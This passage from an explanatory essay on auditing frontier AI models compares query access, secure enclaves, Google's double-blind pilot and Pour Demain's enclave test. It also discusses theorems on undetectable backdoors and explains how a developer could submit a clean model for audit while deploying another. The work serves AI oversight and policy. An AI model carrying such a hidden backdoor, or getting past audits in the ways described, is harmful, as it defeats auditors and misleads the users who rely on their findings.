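If each activation has 16,000 numbers, 16,000 tokens (about the length of a long magazine article) are enough in principle for the kind of reconstruction that Casper and colleagues warn about.

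The developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so a one-gigabyte limit would let out about a thousandth of the model. But an auditor would then have to do its heavy analysis on those servers, because the activations for a single autoencoder can take up 100 terabytes.

If the developer is a suspect, the auditor has a more basic problem, because the developer sees every computation the auditor asks for and could run it on a different model or alter the results.

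### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It is meant to let two parties who don't trust each other run a computation together. The manufacturer puts secret numbers in each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before sending its data.

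Google announced a test of this approach in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators couldn't see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google couldn't see their test prompts. AVERI ran one set of prompts with the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another.

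The pilot protects a source of clean data by keeping the test prompts from Google, so the company can't train on them by accident or on purpose. But the evaluators received only the model's answers, so the pilot gave them no new way to look for a backdoor.

They also had to take a good deal on trust. An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud and took part in the verification. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. The paper doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers use.

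*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving auditors access to a model's internal signals, as well as its answers, without exposing the weights. The proposal combines an enclave, an interface to those signals, and controls on what auditors can take out. The enclave technology is ready for use, according to the paper's abstract, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

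Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has begun to test such a design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that auditors using the design could record activations, steer the model by altering them, and compute gradients for an input. Pour Demain ran an interpretability tool from the UK institute on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made the work take about 33% longer with the tool, but only about 7% longer without it. The difference arose mainly because the tool turns off a shortcut that avoids many small exchanges between the computer's main processor and its graphics chips, and the enclave has to encrypt each one.

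A slowdown of a third wouldn't stop an audit. The test shows that the method works on a very large model, but no developer with secrets to protect took part.

McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform, write that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. An enclave can support the narrower claim that the findings apply to one exact file, because it can record a fingerprint of the weights the auditor examined. To show that customers are using the same weights, the developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves and let customers check the fingerprint. Otherwise, it could submit a clean model for the audit and deploy another.

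Developers may have their own reasons to do this. The security company Irregular reports that a RAND study on weight theft strongly recommends this technology, generally called confidential computing, for models that need protection against states. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, cautioned in October 2025 that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it useful as an extra layer of defence.

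| Arrangement | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from an ordinary account | How the public model answers the auditor's prompts | That the model has no different behaviour on inputs the auditor didn't try |
| Secure room at the developer | The model's internals, and whether records match what staff and systems do | The developer's computers and the completeness of its files |
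| Interface run by the developer | Approved measurements of the model's internals | That the developer used the real model and returned the true results |
| Google's double-blind pilot | Answers to prompts that the developer can't see | The chips, Google's part in verification, some code, and that customers get the same model |
| Enclave with an interface, as in Pour Demain's design | Approved measurements, tied to one exact set of weights | The chips, and that customers get the same model unless the public service proves it |

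### What the theorems support

The signature backdoor shows that queries can fail, however many an efficient defender sends. But the random-features backdoor and the obfuscated circuits defeat efficient defenders who have every weight, so the failure of queries does not show that auditors need the weights.

The argument for access to weights depends on a backdoor that an efficient defender can detect with the weights but not without them. Christiano and colleagues contrived a class of functions that allows such a backdoor, in which each function's description stores one special answer separately. To a defender who can only query the function, all the answers look random, including the altered one, so the defender can only guess. This proves that white-box access can be decisive, but nobody would train a model like that.

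The signature backdoor is a more realistic candidate, because its checker might be visible in the weights. But nobody has proved that an auditor would find the checker in a large network, and an attacker with a practical obfuscator could hide it.

Randomised smoothing and oblivious defence neutralise certain backdoors using only queries, and so can the student vote if compute is unlimited. These results are more useful to whoever runs the model than to an auditor. A bank can smooth its own queries, but an auditor usually has to report on whether the model is safe as it stands. The stronger guarantees also depend on conditions that language models don't meet, so they can't justify limiting auditors to queries.

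The theorems support giving auditors training information at least as well as they support giving them weights. For example, an auditor with the original key could defeat the circuit attack. But an auditor with everything on Casper and colleagues' list could still miss the random-features backdoor, because the list doesn't include the source of the random numbers.

Extra access can't hurt an ideal defender, who could ignore it. The theorems can therefore show that one kind of access is at least as good as another, but they can't show whether the improvement on a real model is worth the security risk. Evidence for that has to come from experiments, including those that Apollo Research and AVERI cite. The impossibility theorems concern deliberate cryptographic disguises, so they have little bearing on the two groups' case for access to activations.

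The theorems about white-box defenders also assume that the defender has the real model. A dishonest developer that can give auditors a clean model instead doesn't need an undetectable backdoor.
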